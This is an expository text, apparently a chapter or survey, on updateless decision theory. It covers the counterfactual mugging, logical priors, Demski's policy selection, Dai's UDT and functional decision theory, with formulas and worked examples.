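The simplest option is to use the beliefs the agent had at some past time. Nobody has to invent them, and an agent that acts on them does what it once wanted. But an agent has had many past selves, so we have to choose which one's beliefs to use. Meacham considers using the agent's first beliefs but finds this uncomfortable, because he sees no reason to prefer them to, say, the last ones. Another problem is that a human's first beliefs would be those of an infant.

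In McClennen's theory, the relevant time is when the agent resolved to follow a plan. Greene describes an agent that recognises the best plan and resolves to follow it as setting a "temporal anchor", and it later judges its acts by how they looked at that moment. This gives a definite time only for agents that made a resolution, and Nesov's agent had no occasion to make one.

### The moment the decision procedure began

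Barnett ties the standpoint to the agent's construction. Barnett's policy-based causal decision theory ranks policies by their effects. A policy can have effects only if something physical embodies it, so Barnett has to say what that thing is and when it came into being. In a deterministic universe, one could in principle work out the agent's policy from the universe's initial state. But if that state counted as the policy, the agent would be treating all of history as something it could choose.

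Barnett therefore locates the policy in the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For a machine, this is the original source code, which could be a computer file or notes on a napkin, as long as the running machine descends from it. For a person, it is some collection of neurons.

This still leaves two ways to evaluate the policies in the mugging. The agent can hold the coin fixed at tails, which favours refusing, or treat it as if it could still land either way, which favours paying. Barnett adopts the second method as a general rule. The agent sets aside everything it observed between starting its decision procedure and acting, and treats each outcome in that interval as still undecided, with the same probabilities as before.

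Greene argues for choosing a date of this kind by comparing the testing of a decision theory to the testing of a medicine. To capture all of a decision theory's effects, the test has to begin when an agent can first adopt the theory. If a predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, no theory the agent adopts can influence the forecast, and a study of such cases would measure the effects of whatever produces agents.

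Barnett states the rule for events in the interval, so the date of an event can decide what the agent does. If Omega tossed its coin the day before a programmer wrote the agent's code, the result falls outside the interval, and the agent may take account of it and refuse to pay. If Omega tossed the coin the day after, the agent should pay, even if it knows exactly the same things about the deal.

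How an agent came to have its algorithm can also matter. Barnett imagines two machines that run the same algorithm and face each other in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In one version, a professor writes the full algorithm on a whiteboard and two students build machines from it. The text on the whiteboard is the policy of both machines, so each can treat its choice of policy as determining what the other does, which favours cooperating. In the other version, the professor only tells the students to build an agent with their favourite decision theory, and they happen to write the same algorithm. Each machine's policy then comes from its own student's design and has no effect on the other machine, which favours defecting. Barnett accepts that the two versions call for different choices and concludes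 that a description of a decision problem has to include this history.

Barnett admits to having no compelling argument for paying in the mugging, and defends the rule by pointing to a different case, where it makes an agent's promises credible. After the toss, Omega tells the agent that the coin was fair and that it landed tails. The rule requires the agent to use the first fact and set aside the second, even though it learns both in the same conversation. One justification is that the coin would have been fair whichever way it landed, so the agent could have known this after either result.

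### Before any evidence

Meacham goes back further, to credences that precede all evidence. He defines the cohesive expected utility of a comprehensive strategy CS as

CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(*w*ᵢ : CS) × iu(*w*ᵢ)

Each *w*ᵢ is a complete way the world might be. ic(*w*ᵢ : CS) is the agent's initial credence in that world, supposing the agent follows CS, and iu(*w*ᵢ) is the utility it initially assigned to that world. The colon can stand for either causal or evidential supposition. The agent follows the strategy with the highest total.

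An agent may not know what its initial credences were. For this case, Meacham has a second formula, which uses the agent's current utilities and averages over the initial credences it might have had, weighted by how likely it now thinks each is. Suppose an agent in the mugging thinks it equally likely that it started out giving heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/1,000. Paying is worth $4,950 if it started at 1/2, and 0.001 × 10,000 − 0.999 × 100 = −$89.90 if it started at 1/1,000. The average is $2,430.05, so by this formula the agent should pay.

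Meacham rejects the agent's first actual beliefs and prefers to read the initial credences as "ur-priors", the credences an agent ought to have if it had no evidence. He also mentions Dennis Whitcomb's suggestion to use the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. Ur-priors are attractive because they do not depend on when the agent came into existence or what it happened to learn first. An agent with no evidence does not know the result of any toss, however long ago it took place.

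Meacham reports that several people asked him why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial credences rather than its current ones. He replies that if by "reasonable" they mean maximising expected utility by current credences, they are assuming that his theory is false. If they are asking why anyone should accept the theory, he answers that it gives the intuitively right verdicts, including in cases where standard agents could avoid disaster only by binding themselves. This is a fair defence of using some earlier credences, but it does not establish which ones the agent should use.

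Bayesians disagree about whether there is a single correct ur-prior. If agents can rationally have different ur-priors, then two agents with the same evidence can disagree about whether to pay Omega without either making a mistake. If there is only one correct ur-prior, we still have to work out what it is.

Greene thinks some of the credences needed are "vague or impossible to specify". Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes its forecast at noon on 1 July 2017, and we read Meacham's formula causally. An agent without evidence does not know what day it is. If the forecast is still to come, the policy of one-boxing is worth about $999,000 more than the policy of two-boxing, because it leads the predictor to put the million in the box. If the forecast has already been made, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. Let *p* be the agent's probability that the forecast is still to come. One-boxing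 is the better policy if 999,000*p* is greater than 1,000(1 − *p*), that is, if *p* is greater than 0.001.

Greene sees no way to determine what *p* should be for an agent with no evidence. He adds that one can change the recommendation by placing the forecast nearer the beginning of the period in which the agent might find itself, or by making the two prizes more equal. But agents whose theory recommends one-boxing still do best in these variants.

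An evidential reading of the formula avoids this difficulty, because one-boxing is good news whatever the date. Greene rejects this reading because of the smoking lesion case, in which a lesion causes cancer and also disposes people to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent may give up smoking because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. The case is also awkward for Barnett, who has to say whether a lesion that influences how a person decides is part of that person's decision procedure. Barnett concedes that the place to draw the line "appears worryingly arbitrary".

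### A different time or different evidence

Barnett adopts a more basic criticism of ur-priors from Greene. Greene holds that when we think about Newcomb's problem or a prisoner's dilemma between twins, we reason from a different point in time but with the same evidence. Someone who knows all about the boxes can work out which policy would have been best before the prediction without forgetting anything. Barnett concludes that an agent should keep its current credences and change only the time from which it traces its policy's effects.

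This describes Newcomb's problem well, but it does not fit the mugging. If the agent imagines itself on the day before the toss but still knows that the coin will land tails, a policy of paying still loses $100. To favour paying, the agent must also set aside the result of the toss, which changes its evidence. Barnett's rule about observations in the interval makes this change. It is a smaller change than Meacham's, since the agent can still use what it knows about Omega and the odds.

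### How much depends on the prior

With a perfect predictor and a prior probability *p* of heads, paying in the original mugging is worth 10,000*p* − 100(1 − *p*) dollars, and refusing is worth nothing. Paying is therefore better whenever *p* exceeds 100/10,100, or about 1%.

| Prior probability of heads | Value of paying | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4,950 | Pay |
| 10% | $910 | Pay |
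| 2% | $102 | Pay |
| 0.1% | −$89.90 | Refuse |
| 0% | −$100 | Refuse |

With Barnett's stakes of $5 and $1,000,000, the threshold is only about five in a million. A less reliable predictor raises the threshold. If Omega is right 60% of the time, the prior probability of heads in the original mugging must exceed about 4.8%.

An agent that starts out certain of tails should refuse, and it is still updateless when it does, because its prior already contains what another agent would learn from the toss. Meacham describes a similar case, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent sees the contents of both boxes before choosing. An evidential agent that could bind itself beforehand would bind itself to one-boxing, but if its initial credences already include the contents of the boxes, it will take both and end up poor.

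Meacham doesn't count this against the agent's decision rule. He says that if the agent knows the chances, its initial credences violate something like the Principal Principle, which requires credences to match known chances. The principle helps with a coin that everyone knows to be fair, but many of the probabilities an agent would need have no known chance to match.

It may seem that no sensible earlier self would have planned for a being as unlikely as Omega. That alone makes no difference to which policy is best. If the earlier self gives the whole story a probability of one in a billion, the possible gain and the possible loss both shrink by the same factor, and paying is still worth more than refusing. (An earlier self that has never thought of Omega at all is a different matter.)

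Improbable alternatives can change the answer, though. Suppose the prior also includes a being that gives $10,000 to agents who would refuse Omega, and that this being is exactly as likely as Omega's coin landing heads. The two rewards then cancel out, so the only remaining difference between paying and refusing is the $100 that paying loses after tails. Whether to pay therefore depends on how likely the earlier self thought each being was.

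The prior must also cover how the offer came about. Barnett considers a psychologist who keeps tossing the coin until it lands tails and only then approaches the agent. An agent that always pays seems easy to exploit this way. Barnett replies that this is a different decision problem, in which the agent should refuse because the psychologist was never going to pay a reward. This reply works only if the agent knows or suspects what the psychologist is doing.

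### A digit of pi in place of the coin

Suppose Omega replaces the coin with the parity of a distant digit of pi, with even standing for tails and odd for heads. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit can reasonably treat the two as equally likely, so the policy of paying looks as good as it did with the coin. But once the agent has calculated that the digit is even, it knows that the digit could never have been odd.

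The LessWrong post *should logical probabilities be updateless too* presents this as a problem for programmers. A programmer who thinks the digit is equally likely to be odd or even will want her program to pay later, even if by then it has a proof that the digit is even. With that proof, the program would be paying because of a fact as certain to it as 2 + 2 = 4. The post concludes that if a program treats its uncertainty about mathematics enough like ordinary probability to bet on digits of pi, it seems to need an unchanging "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical statements, to be consistent.

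*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the same conflict between two agents. A weak agent that can't calculate the digit should agree to pay, while a strong agent, for whom the answer is as obvious as 1 = 1, should refuse. But the weak agent, if asked to write the strong one, would want it to pay. The notes suggest that an agent following the right theory might refuse to calculate certain things and inherit its logical prior from creators who couldn't calculate them.

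A prior of this kind is harder to justify than a prior over coin tosses, which can land either way. Since no possible world contains a different digit of pi, an agent that pays gives up money for the sake of a situation that could not have existed. The post asks whether an agent should really accept bargains that help copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5.

Commenters on the post disagree about how much this matters. One imagines a safe whose combination depends on an unsolved mathematical problem. Our ignorance of the safe's contents is ordinary, yet it feels exactly like our ignorance of the solution. Another commenter thinks the two kinds differ. In the usual updateless theory, an agent learns from an observation which of a fixed collection of possible worlds it is in, but a mathematical discovery can change the collection and therefore the value of every policy. That commenter tentatively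 concludes that the agent should not pay.

Such a prior is also hard to compute, and even to define. Under the ordinary rules of probability, a statement must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. The axioms of arithmetic imply every digit of pi, so an agent that is certain of the axioms should already be certain of the digit. One commenter replies that even odds are consistent with what the agent has worked out so far. That is a natural view of a reasoner with limited time, but it means the ordinary rules no longer determine the reasoner's probabilities.

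Omega's forecast also poses a difficulty. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done if it had found the digit to be even. But an agent that calculated correctly would have found that it was odd. One commenter therefore calls the case ill-defined unless Omega can lie to the agent about the digit. Another suggests that Omega look for proofs of "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", and rely on the shorter one. Both statements may have proofs, because anything follows from a false premise. A third objects that this could penalise an agent merely because the digit's value has a very short proof.

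Finally, Omega may have chosen the digit because it knew the digit was even. Another commenter proposes that Omega toss a coin to decide whether to ask for money on an odd digit or an even one. This prevents Omega from rigging the game, but it brings back an ordinary coin toss and so avoids the puzzle about mathematics instead of solving it.

### Letting a weaker reasoner choose the policy

Abram Demski, posting as abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes a way to get an earlier standpoint on mathematical facts without writing down a logical prior by hand. The proposal uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a simulated market in which simple programs bet on them. Its probabilities improve the longer it runs. An agent that could run the market up to stage *n* stops first at a much earlier stage,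 *f*(*n*), and chooses its policy there. One of Demski's examples is *f*(*n*) = log *n*, which is only about 14 when *n* is a million. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the market to stage *f*(*n*).
2. It considers a list of policies, each of which is a program that takes the later state of the market as input and returns an act. The early market estimates how much utility to expect from each.
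3. It adopts the policy with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random trials that give it evidence about the others.
4. It runs the market to stage *n* and lets the chosen policy use the result to select an act.

In the mugging with pi, the early market cannot yet calculate the digit, so the best policy by its estimates is to pay if the digit turns out to be even. The later market calculates that the digit is even, and the agent pays. The agent still calculates the digit, but it has decided in advance how to use the result.

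The early stage may be too weak to state the problem it is deciding about, because *n* can be too large to appear in any statement the market has begun to trade. Demski therefore has it choose a policy for an unspecified problem of roughly the right size, and the policy handles the details later. The list of policies also has to grow slowly, or the early market could keep choosing new policies whose value it had overestimated.

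How early the agent must choose its policy depends on the problem. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem has less computing power than the agent, the agent must choose at an early stage that is weak enough for the predictor to simulate. The predictor can then see that the agent has adopted a policy of one-boxing.

In another of Demski's cases, a creator inspects an agent's code and runs it only if it will plant flowers. The agent would prefer not to plant flowers, but never existing would be worse. An early stage that does not know whether the agent exists will choose the policy of planting them. If the agent's starting assumptions include facts about itself from which it can infer that it exists, it cannot use this solution.

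Demski's results concern the long run, as *n* grows. The agent eventually pays in the mugging, provided that the market at stage *f*(*n*) can't yet calculate the digit. If *f* grows more slowly, the agent can handle harder bargains, including ones that depend on fairly easy calculations. But it then takes longer to reach reasonable policies, and in Demski's words has to "accept crazier possibilities". If *f* grows faster, the earlier self has better judgement, but it may already know the digit, in which case it has no reason to choose a policy of paying.

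Going back to the start of the process does not work either. The researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested looking for muggings there and deciding immediately how to respond, but Demski replied that the market's initial beliefs would not be good enough to recognise a mugging.

The method fails on some problems whatever *f* is. In one, an agent gets 5 for staying on its side of a bridge and 10 for crossing, but if it crosses as one of its random trials, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. The agent does best to cross deliberately. Demski sketches a proof that the early stage, once it is powerful enough, will conclude that crossing is worth 0 and choose to stay. Slowing *f* down only delays this. The early stage's choice is also locked in, so the agent may be unable to use its later, better reasoning to choose another policy.

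Demski calls the method a "dirty hack" because it gives no guidance on choosing *f*. In a later comment, Richard Ngo suggests adding an even earlier stage that decides how to use the early stage. Martín Soto replies that extra stages protect better against learning too much, but also leave more to a very early reasoner that makes silly decisions. He thinks the problem has no general solution, because an agent can know which information to leave out only if it has thought about that information for a long time, and so has already updated on it, or if it was lucky in its prior.

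Demski would rather find a way to respect human intuitions about what to be updateless about, since an AI could make a serious mistake by forgetting so much that it hands over control to beings we do not think exist, or so little that it misses the chance to coordinate with others.

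## Working out the best policy from the earlier standpoint

Once an agent has settled on a prior, it can find the best policy by calculation. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the procedure exactly:

1. The agent lists every observation it might make.
2. It lists every policy, meaning every way of assigning an available act to each of those observations.
3. It calculates the expected utility of each policy under the prior.
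4. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility.
5. It looks up the act that this policy assigns to the observation it has actually made, and performs that act.

The agent uses its actual observation only in step 5. It could complete the other steps before observing anything, and if it remembers the best policy, it never has to calculate an expected utility again.

The formula for step 3 is

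EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

Here *f* is a policy, *E* is a complete possible history, and U(*E*) is the utility of that history. M(*f*, *E*) is the probability, judged from the earlier standpoint, that *E* will happen if the agent follows *f*. The sum runs over all histories, and for each policy their probabilities add up to 1. If *f*\* is the policy with the highest total, an agent that observes *x* performs the act *f*\*(*x*).

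In the counterfactual mugging, M assigns probability one half to the history in which the coin lands heads and the agent receives $10,000 if the agent's policy is to pay, and probability zero if the policy is to refuse. The formula has no term for a predictor. Omega's forecast affects the result only through M, so most of the difficulty is in working out what M should be.

### The world as a program

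In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision procedure, S. S receives an input containing all the AI's memories and sensory data, and returns an output. Dai treats the world as a program that calls S wherever the AI makes a decision. If S returned a different output, the program would run differently from that point on, and the AI can trace the difference.

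Dai's model of the mugging, in which Omega asks for money after heads, amounts to this:

```
World(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin is heads:
        if S(heads) is "pay", take 100 from balance
    if coin is tails:
        if Forecast(S, heads) is "pay", add 10,000 to balance
```

If S pays, the agent ends up with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. If S refuses, the agent has $100 either way. The difference is the same $4,950 as before.

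This program calls S only in the heads branch. The tails branch runs Omega's forecasting routine, whose code may look nothing like S, so the agent has to examine that routine and judge how closely its result would follow S's output. Dai gives this job to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine, which supplies the probabilities that McAllister writes as M. Paying is the better choice if it raises Omega's probability of forecasting payment by more than one percentage point. Dai leaves open how the subroutine would work. McAllister adds that the subroutine doesn't need complete access to the world's source code, as long as it can estimate how the world would respond to the agent's output.

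Dai's agent does not set the probability of tails to zero when it receives the input "heads". It ignores a part of the world only if that part never calls S with this input and doesn't depend logically on what S would return for it. The tails branch depends on that output through the forecast.

Without such a connection, the same method can reproduce ordinary updating. In another of Dai's examples, someone draws balls one at a time, without replacement, from an urn of five red and five white. Before each draw, the agent gives a probability that the ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. A policy here assigns a prediction to every possible sequence of earlier draws. The policy with the best average score is to give the proportion of red balls among those left, which is 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two,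 just as an agent that updated after every draw would.

### Two copies that must choose differently

In Dai's 2009 theory, an agent that received an input chose the output that was best for that input under its prior. The theory did not yet compare whole policies. Dai had assumed that an agent choosing this way would follow the best policy, but found a counterexample in 2010.

Omega copies an agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating. Omega gives each of them $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one.

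Copy 1 wants to know what choosing A would imply about copy 2, which runs the same procedure on a different input. Suppose it implies that copy 2 also chooses A. By symmetry, choosing B would imply that copy 2 chooses B, so copy 1 expects $0 from either choice, which can't be right. Suppose instead that choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses B, and choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A. Copy 1 then expects $10 from either choice and might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses A, so neither gets anything.

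Dai's solution was to have each copy set its number aside and compare whole policies:

| Policy | Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | $0 |
| Always B | B | B | $0 |
| A if 1, B if 2 | A | B | $10 |
| B if 1, A if 2 | B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best, so the agent needs a rule for breaking ties, such as taking whichever comes first in the list. Both copies then choose "A if 1, B if 2", and each takes the action listed for its own number. If they had applied the same rule to single acts, both would have chosen A. They would do better if each tossed a coin, but they would still match half the time and expect only $5 apiece. Dai named the repaired theory UDT1.1, and the original became UDT1.

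The flaw also appears when one arrangement is better than the other. Suppose the copies get $10 each if copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, but $6 each for the reverse. If each expects the other to follow the $6 arrangement, neither can gain by switching alone, because they would then choose the same letter and get nothing. Game theorists call this combination of choices a Nash equilibrium. The online post *UDT1.01* compares the versions of an agent in different situations to players who all want the same thing, and points out that such players can still get stuck in an equilibrium that is worse for all of them. An agent that compares whole policies picks the one worth $10.

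One could rescue Dai's original theory by choosing the agent's mathematical intuition carefully. If copy 1 is sure that copy 2 will choose B whatever happens, and copy 2 is equally sure that copy 1 will choose A, both choose correctly and their beliefs turn out to be true. But whoever builds the agent has to supply these beliefs, and with other beliefs the same agent would choose badly. Comparing policies gives the right answer without relying on such beliefs.

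Dai's solution is straightforward only if the agents share the same code and the same preferences. Suppose two agents get nothing unless they choose differently, and one way of doing so gives the first agent 4 and the second 5, while the other gives the first 5 and the second 4. The agents then disagree about which policy is best. Dai suspected there might be no general way to derive a fair outcome from the reasoning of agents that each pursue their own preferences, since such reasoning had already failed for two copies that wanted the same thing.

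### What a policy can influence

M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of history *E* if the agent follows policy *f*. This "if" is as ambiguous for policies as it is for acts. The probability can take into account only what the policy causes, everything the policy is evidence for, or everything that follows logically from the output of the agent's decision procedure.

Barnett counts only causal effects, and evaluates an act *a* by the formula

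EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*o* | do(POLICY = π*ₐ*)) × U(*o*)

where π*ₐ* means being the kind of agent that does *a* in this decision problem, and the sum runs over the outcomes *o*. This is the formula of causal decision theory, except that the imagined intervention changes the policy instead of the act. In Newcomb's problem, changing the act leaves the contents of the opaque box as they were. But the agent's policy already existed when the predictor studied the agent, and it causes both the forecast and the act. Changing the policy therefore changes what is in the box, and the agent takes one box.

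Because this account requires a physical cause, Barnett's two machines, which run independently written copies of one algorithm, defect against each other. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) imagine two working calculators on opposite sides of the universe, made by species that never met. If one shows 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, we can be confident that the other will too, although neither influences the other. In their twin prisoner's dilemma, each player earns $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. At those stakes, Barnett's machines would earn only $1,000 each, even if both knew that their algorithms were identical.

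Barnett's formula also compares only policies that differ in the present act. It would therefore face the original difficulty in Dai's case of the two copies, unless the copies treated both choices as a single decision.

An evidential account evaluates a policy by what following it would indicate. The two machines then cooperate, because what one does shows what the other will do. But this account also gives weight to correlations that the agent cannot exploit, such as the one between smoking and cancer in the smoking lesion case. In their version, Yudkowsky and Soares value smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000, and suppose that 99% of people with the lesion get cancer, as do 1% of people without it. If 80% of people whose policy is to smoke have the lesion, and 20% of those whose policy is to abstain have it, then smoking has an evidential value of 1,000 + 0.206 × 1,000,000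 = $207,000, and abstaining has 0.794 × 1,000,000 = $794,000. The evidential agent therefore abstains, even though abstaining does not prevent cancer.

Some evidential decision theorists answer with the "tickle defence". They argue that the urge to smoke is already evidence of the lesion, so someone who feels it learns nothing more about the lesion by deciding to smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares note that this defence can produce a version of EDT that smokes, but that this version takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The defence also helps an updateless agent less, because such an agent ranks its policies from a standpoint at which it hasn't yet noticed any urge.

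An evidential agent also cannot evaluate a policy it is certain not to follow, because the conditional probability would involve dividing by zero. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that is certain it will take both boxes cannot evaluate taking only one. Even if the agent is only nearly certain, its own reliability can mislead it. Suppose it has to pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If it learned that it had taken the $1 bill, it would conclude that it must have had an excellent reason, such as a man nearby who was buying $1 bills for $1,000, so it can wrongly judge that taking the $1 bill is a good idea.

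Yudkowsky and Soares propose a logical account, functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent regards its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output of that function would lead to the best outcome. They say that two systems computing the same function "subjunctively depend" on it, whether or not they have a common cause. FDT selects the act *a* that maximises

𝔼(V | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

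where 𝔼 is the expected value, V is utility, *P* is the agent's beliefs, *x* is what it has observed, and *G* is a graph showing which things depend on which. The expression FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) stands for the output of the agent's own function. When the agent observes something, it doesn't revise *P*, but considers the function's output for that observation.

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the expected value under FDT is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. FDT also recommends smoking in the smoking lesion problem, because the lesion neither computes nor models the agent's decision function. The formula varies the output for only one observation, but Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that compares whole policies. The two versions give different answers in some problems with several agents.

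| What counts as a policy's influence | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Machines with independently written copies of one algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its causal effects | One box | Smoke | Defect |
| Whatever it is evidence for | One box | Abstain | Cooperate |
| Whatever follows logically from the procedure's output | One box | Smoke | Cooperate |

Anyone who thinks that an agent should smoke and that the machines should cooperate will prefer the logical account. However, its advocates cannot yet say in general what would follow if the function's output were different.

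### Supposing that a function gives a different output

If a function outputs A for a given input, that is a necessary truth, just as it is that 6288 and 1048 add up to 7336. To evaluate B, an FDT agent has to suppose that the function outputs B for the same input, which is logically impossible. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so the supposition implies both that B will earn the agent a fortune and that it will earn the agent nothing. Barnett objects that FDT could therefore recommend any act.

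Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, show how this can happen in a precisely defined procedure. The procedure goes through the outcomes from best to worst, and for each one it checks the acts in turn for a proof that performing the act leads to that outcome. It selects the first act for which it finds a proof. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the agent's best outcome is a payoff of 3, for defecting while the copy cooperates. The procedure finds no proof that either act leads to 3, because the copy always does the same as the agent. It does find a proof that cooperating leads to 2, so it cooperates.

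Suppose we use the procedure to find the best act for a different agent, whose code always selects Low. High would lead to an outcome of 3, Medium to 2 and Low to 1. We can easily prove that this agent does not select Medium. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so we can also prove that if the agent selects Medium, the outcome is 3. If the procedure checks Medium before High, it recommends Medium.

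Soares and Fallenstein explain that the procedure avoids this mistake when it evaluates its own acts. If it could prove that it would not perform some act, it could also prove that the act leads to the best outcome. It would then have to select either that act, contradicting the first proof, or another act that it could prove leads to the best outcome. But using the procedure requires determining whether proofs exist, which no computer can do in general, and the procedure has trouble with problems that involve chance.

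Soares and Fallenstein also consider drawing a graph in which one node stands for the agent's algorithm, much like the graph that FDT requires. To draw it, the agent would have to recognise its own algorithm in an opponent, even if it were disguised or written in another programming language. The agent would also need to know how a change in its output affects an opponent that copies it 80% of the time, or one that bases its choices on a rough model of the agent. They know of no general rule for this.

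Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical, not philosophical. They point out that mathematicians can reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also has a narrower task, since it only needs to know how things like a predictor's forecast would change. These are fair reasons to hope for a solution, but the mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, while an agent that can predict its own output may already know that the supposition is false. Yudkowsky and Soares call working out these dependencies "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory.

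Schwarz questions why Yudkowsky and Soares describe the supposition as a mathematical falsehood, since one could instead ask what would happen if the agent used a different function. They reject this alternative because the predictor has modelled the function the agent actually uses. The agent would still have to imagine the predictor forecasting as if that function behaved differently, which brings back the impossible supposition.

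Barnett disagrees, arguing that a programmer could have written different source code and that a predictor who read it would have made a different forecast. We can suppose this without contradiction. The answer is good when the predictor's information comes from the agent's code, but it doesn't apply to the two calculators, which have no common source that anyone could have changed.

### The stranger who tosses until tails

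An agent that describes the world wrongly will choose the wrong policy, whichever account of influence it uses. For example, Barnett's psychologist keeps tossing the coin until it lands tails and only then asks for money. An agent that models this as Nesov's case will calculate that paying is worth $4,950. But a correct program for this world has no branch in which anyone receives $10,000, so paying always loses $100.

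In either case, the agent sees only a coin showing tails and a stranger asking for money. If it cannot tell the strangers apart, it has to use one policy for both. Let *r* be the prior probability that the stranger is honest and tosses only once. Paying is then worth 4,950*r* − 100(1 − *r*) dollars, which is positive if *r* is greater than about 2%. Because the possible reward is so large, the agent should pay even if it thinks the stranger is far more likely to be a cheat.

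The value of *r* may depend on the policy. Cheats have no reason to approach people who refuse, so a cheat who can find out who pays will approach only payers. The agent must therefore evaluate the policy of paying using the value *r* would have if the agent were a payer, which could be well below 2%. The agent can also do better by listing its possible observations in more detail. If it can check whether the stranger has ever paid anyone after heads, it can adopt a policy of paying only strangers who have.

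### The cost of comparing every policy

An agent with *k* acts available after each of *m* observations has *kᵐ* policies to compare. That is only four for Dai's two copies, but the number grows very quickly when an agent makes several observations in succession, because a policy has to cover every sequence of observations. With two possible observations and two acts at each step, the numbers are:

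| Steps | Situations in which the agent must act | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 5 | 31 | About 2.1 billion |
| 10 | 1,023 | About 9 × 10³⁰⁷ |

In general, *UDT1.01* puts the running time at roughly |A| raised to the power |O|*ⁿ*, multiplied by the time it takes to evaluate one policy. Here |A| is the number of acts, |O| is the number of possible observations at each step, and *n* is the number of steps.

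No search that skips some policies is guaranteed to find the best one in every possible world, because for any skipped policy, one can invent a world that rewards the agent only if it follows that policy exactly. Describing such a world can take an enormous amount of data, since the description has to include how the world responds to each policy. *UDT1.01* argues that theories of policy selection usually hide this data in the problem statement, without explaining how an agent could have learned it.

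According to the post, progress requires considering a narrower range of worlds. If nothing depends on what the agent would do in other situations, it can start from the last step and work backwards. In the ten-step case, that means choosing between two acts in each of 1,023 situations, which is easy. Intermediate cases, where some predictors respond to some parts of the policy, are harder.

Dai describes an exhaustive search only for simplicity and expects a real agent to use something better. For the urn, he suggests generating policies at random, calculating each one's average score, and keeping a good one. Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that an agent with a realistic model of the world could not fully carry out their calculations, but they expect approximate versions of CDT, EDT and FDT to have much the same relative strengths as the ideal ones. That is plausible for simple problems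 like Newcomb's, but an agent that overlooks a predictor or misjudges its accuracy could lose the advantage.

### Whether to use expected value

Steps 3 and 4 of the procedure rank policies by expected utility, but an agent could use another method, such as maximin or Buchak's risk-weighted rule, and still choose its policy from the earlier standpoint. Dai called expected utility a "temporary placeholder" for dealing with uncertainty about mathematics.

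Maximising expected utility can also require a different policy from maximising expected money. In Dai's program, the agent starts with $100, so paying leaves it with nothing if the coin lands heads. If its utility is the logarithm of its balance, having nothing is infinitely bad, and the best policy is to refuse. If its utility is the square root of its balance, it should pay, because paying has an expected utility of about 50 and refusing has a utility of 10.

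Dai's theory also allows for attitudes to risk that no such function of money can express. It lets the agent treat heads and tails as two separate programs and assign a utility to the resulting pair of histories. For example, that utility could be the lower of the two balances. Paying then scores 0 and refusing scores 100, so the agent refuses, just as it would under maximin. A weighted average of the two histories is appropriate only if the value the agent places on what happens in one doesn't depend on what happens in the other.

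One common argument for expected utility theory is also weaker for an agent that chooses its policy in advance. Under the theory's independence axiom, someone who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it after both are mixed with the same chance of some third outcome. People who violate this axiom may make a plan and then want to abandon it partway through, which can lose them money. An agent that chooses a policy once and keeps to it avoids this loss even if its preferences violate independence, so it would need some other reason to accept the axiom.

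## When the policy differs from what an updated agent would do

In most decisions, an agent that follows the best policy does what it would have done by updating. The two methods can lead to different actions when someone predicts what the agent will do, when the agent forgets, or when its preferences violate expected utility theory.

### Why the two methods usually agree

Suppose an agent will make one of several observations and then act. In the simplest case, the expected utility of a policy *f* is

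EU(*f*) = Σ P(*x*) × V(*x*, *f*(*x*))

Here P(*x*) is the prior probability of observing *x*, and V(*x*, *a*) is the expected utility of doing *a* after observing *x*. This formula is correct if neither the chance of an observation nor the payoff after it depends on what the agent would do after other observations. Under that condition, P(*x*) can't depend on the policy at all, because the probabilities add up to 1, so an act that made the observation it follows more likely would have to make another one less likely.

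Each act appears in only one term, so the agent can maximise the sum by maximising each term separately. An agent that has updated on *x* ranks its acts by V(*x*, *a*). The policy's term for *x* is V(*x*, *a*) multiplied by P(*x*), and multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the ranking. Both methods therefore give the same act, apart from ties, after any observation with positive prior probability. If the prior probability is zero, the term is zero whatever the agent does, so an optimal policy can include any act after *x*.

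Dai's urn of five red and five white balls, from *Towards a New Decision Theory*, shows this at work. The first ball is red half the time, which leaves four red balls among nine. If the agent then gives red a probability of *q*, that prediction contributes

1/2 × [4/9 × log *q* + 5/9 × log(1 − *q*)]

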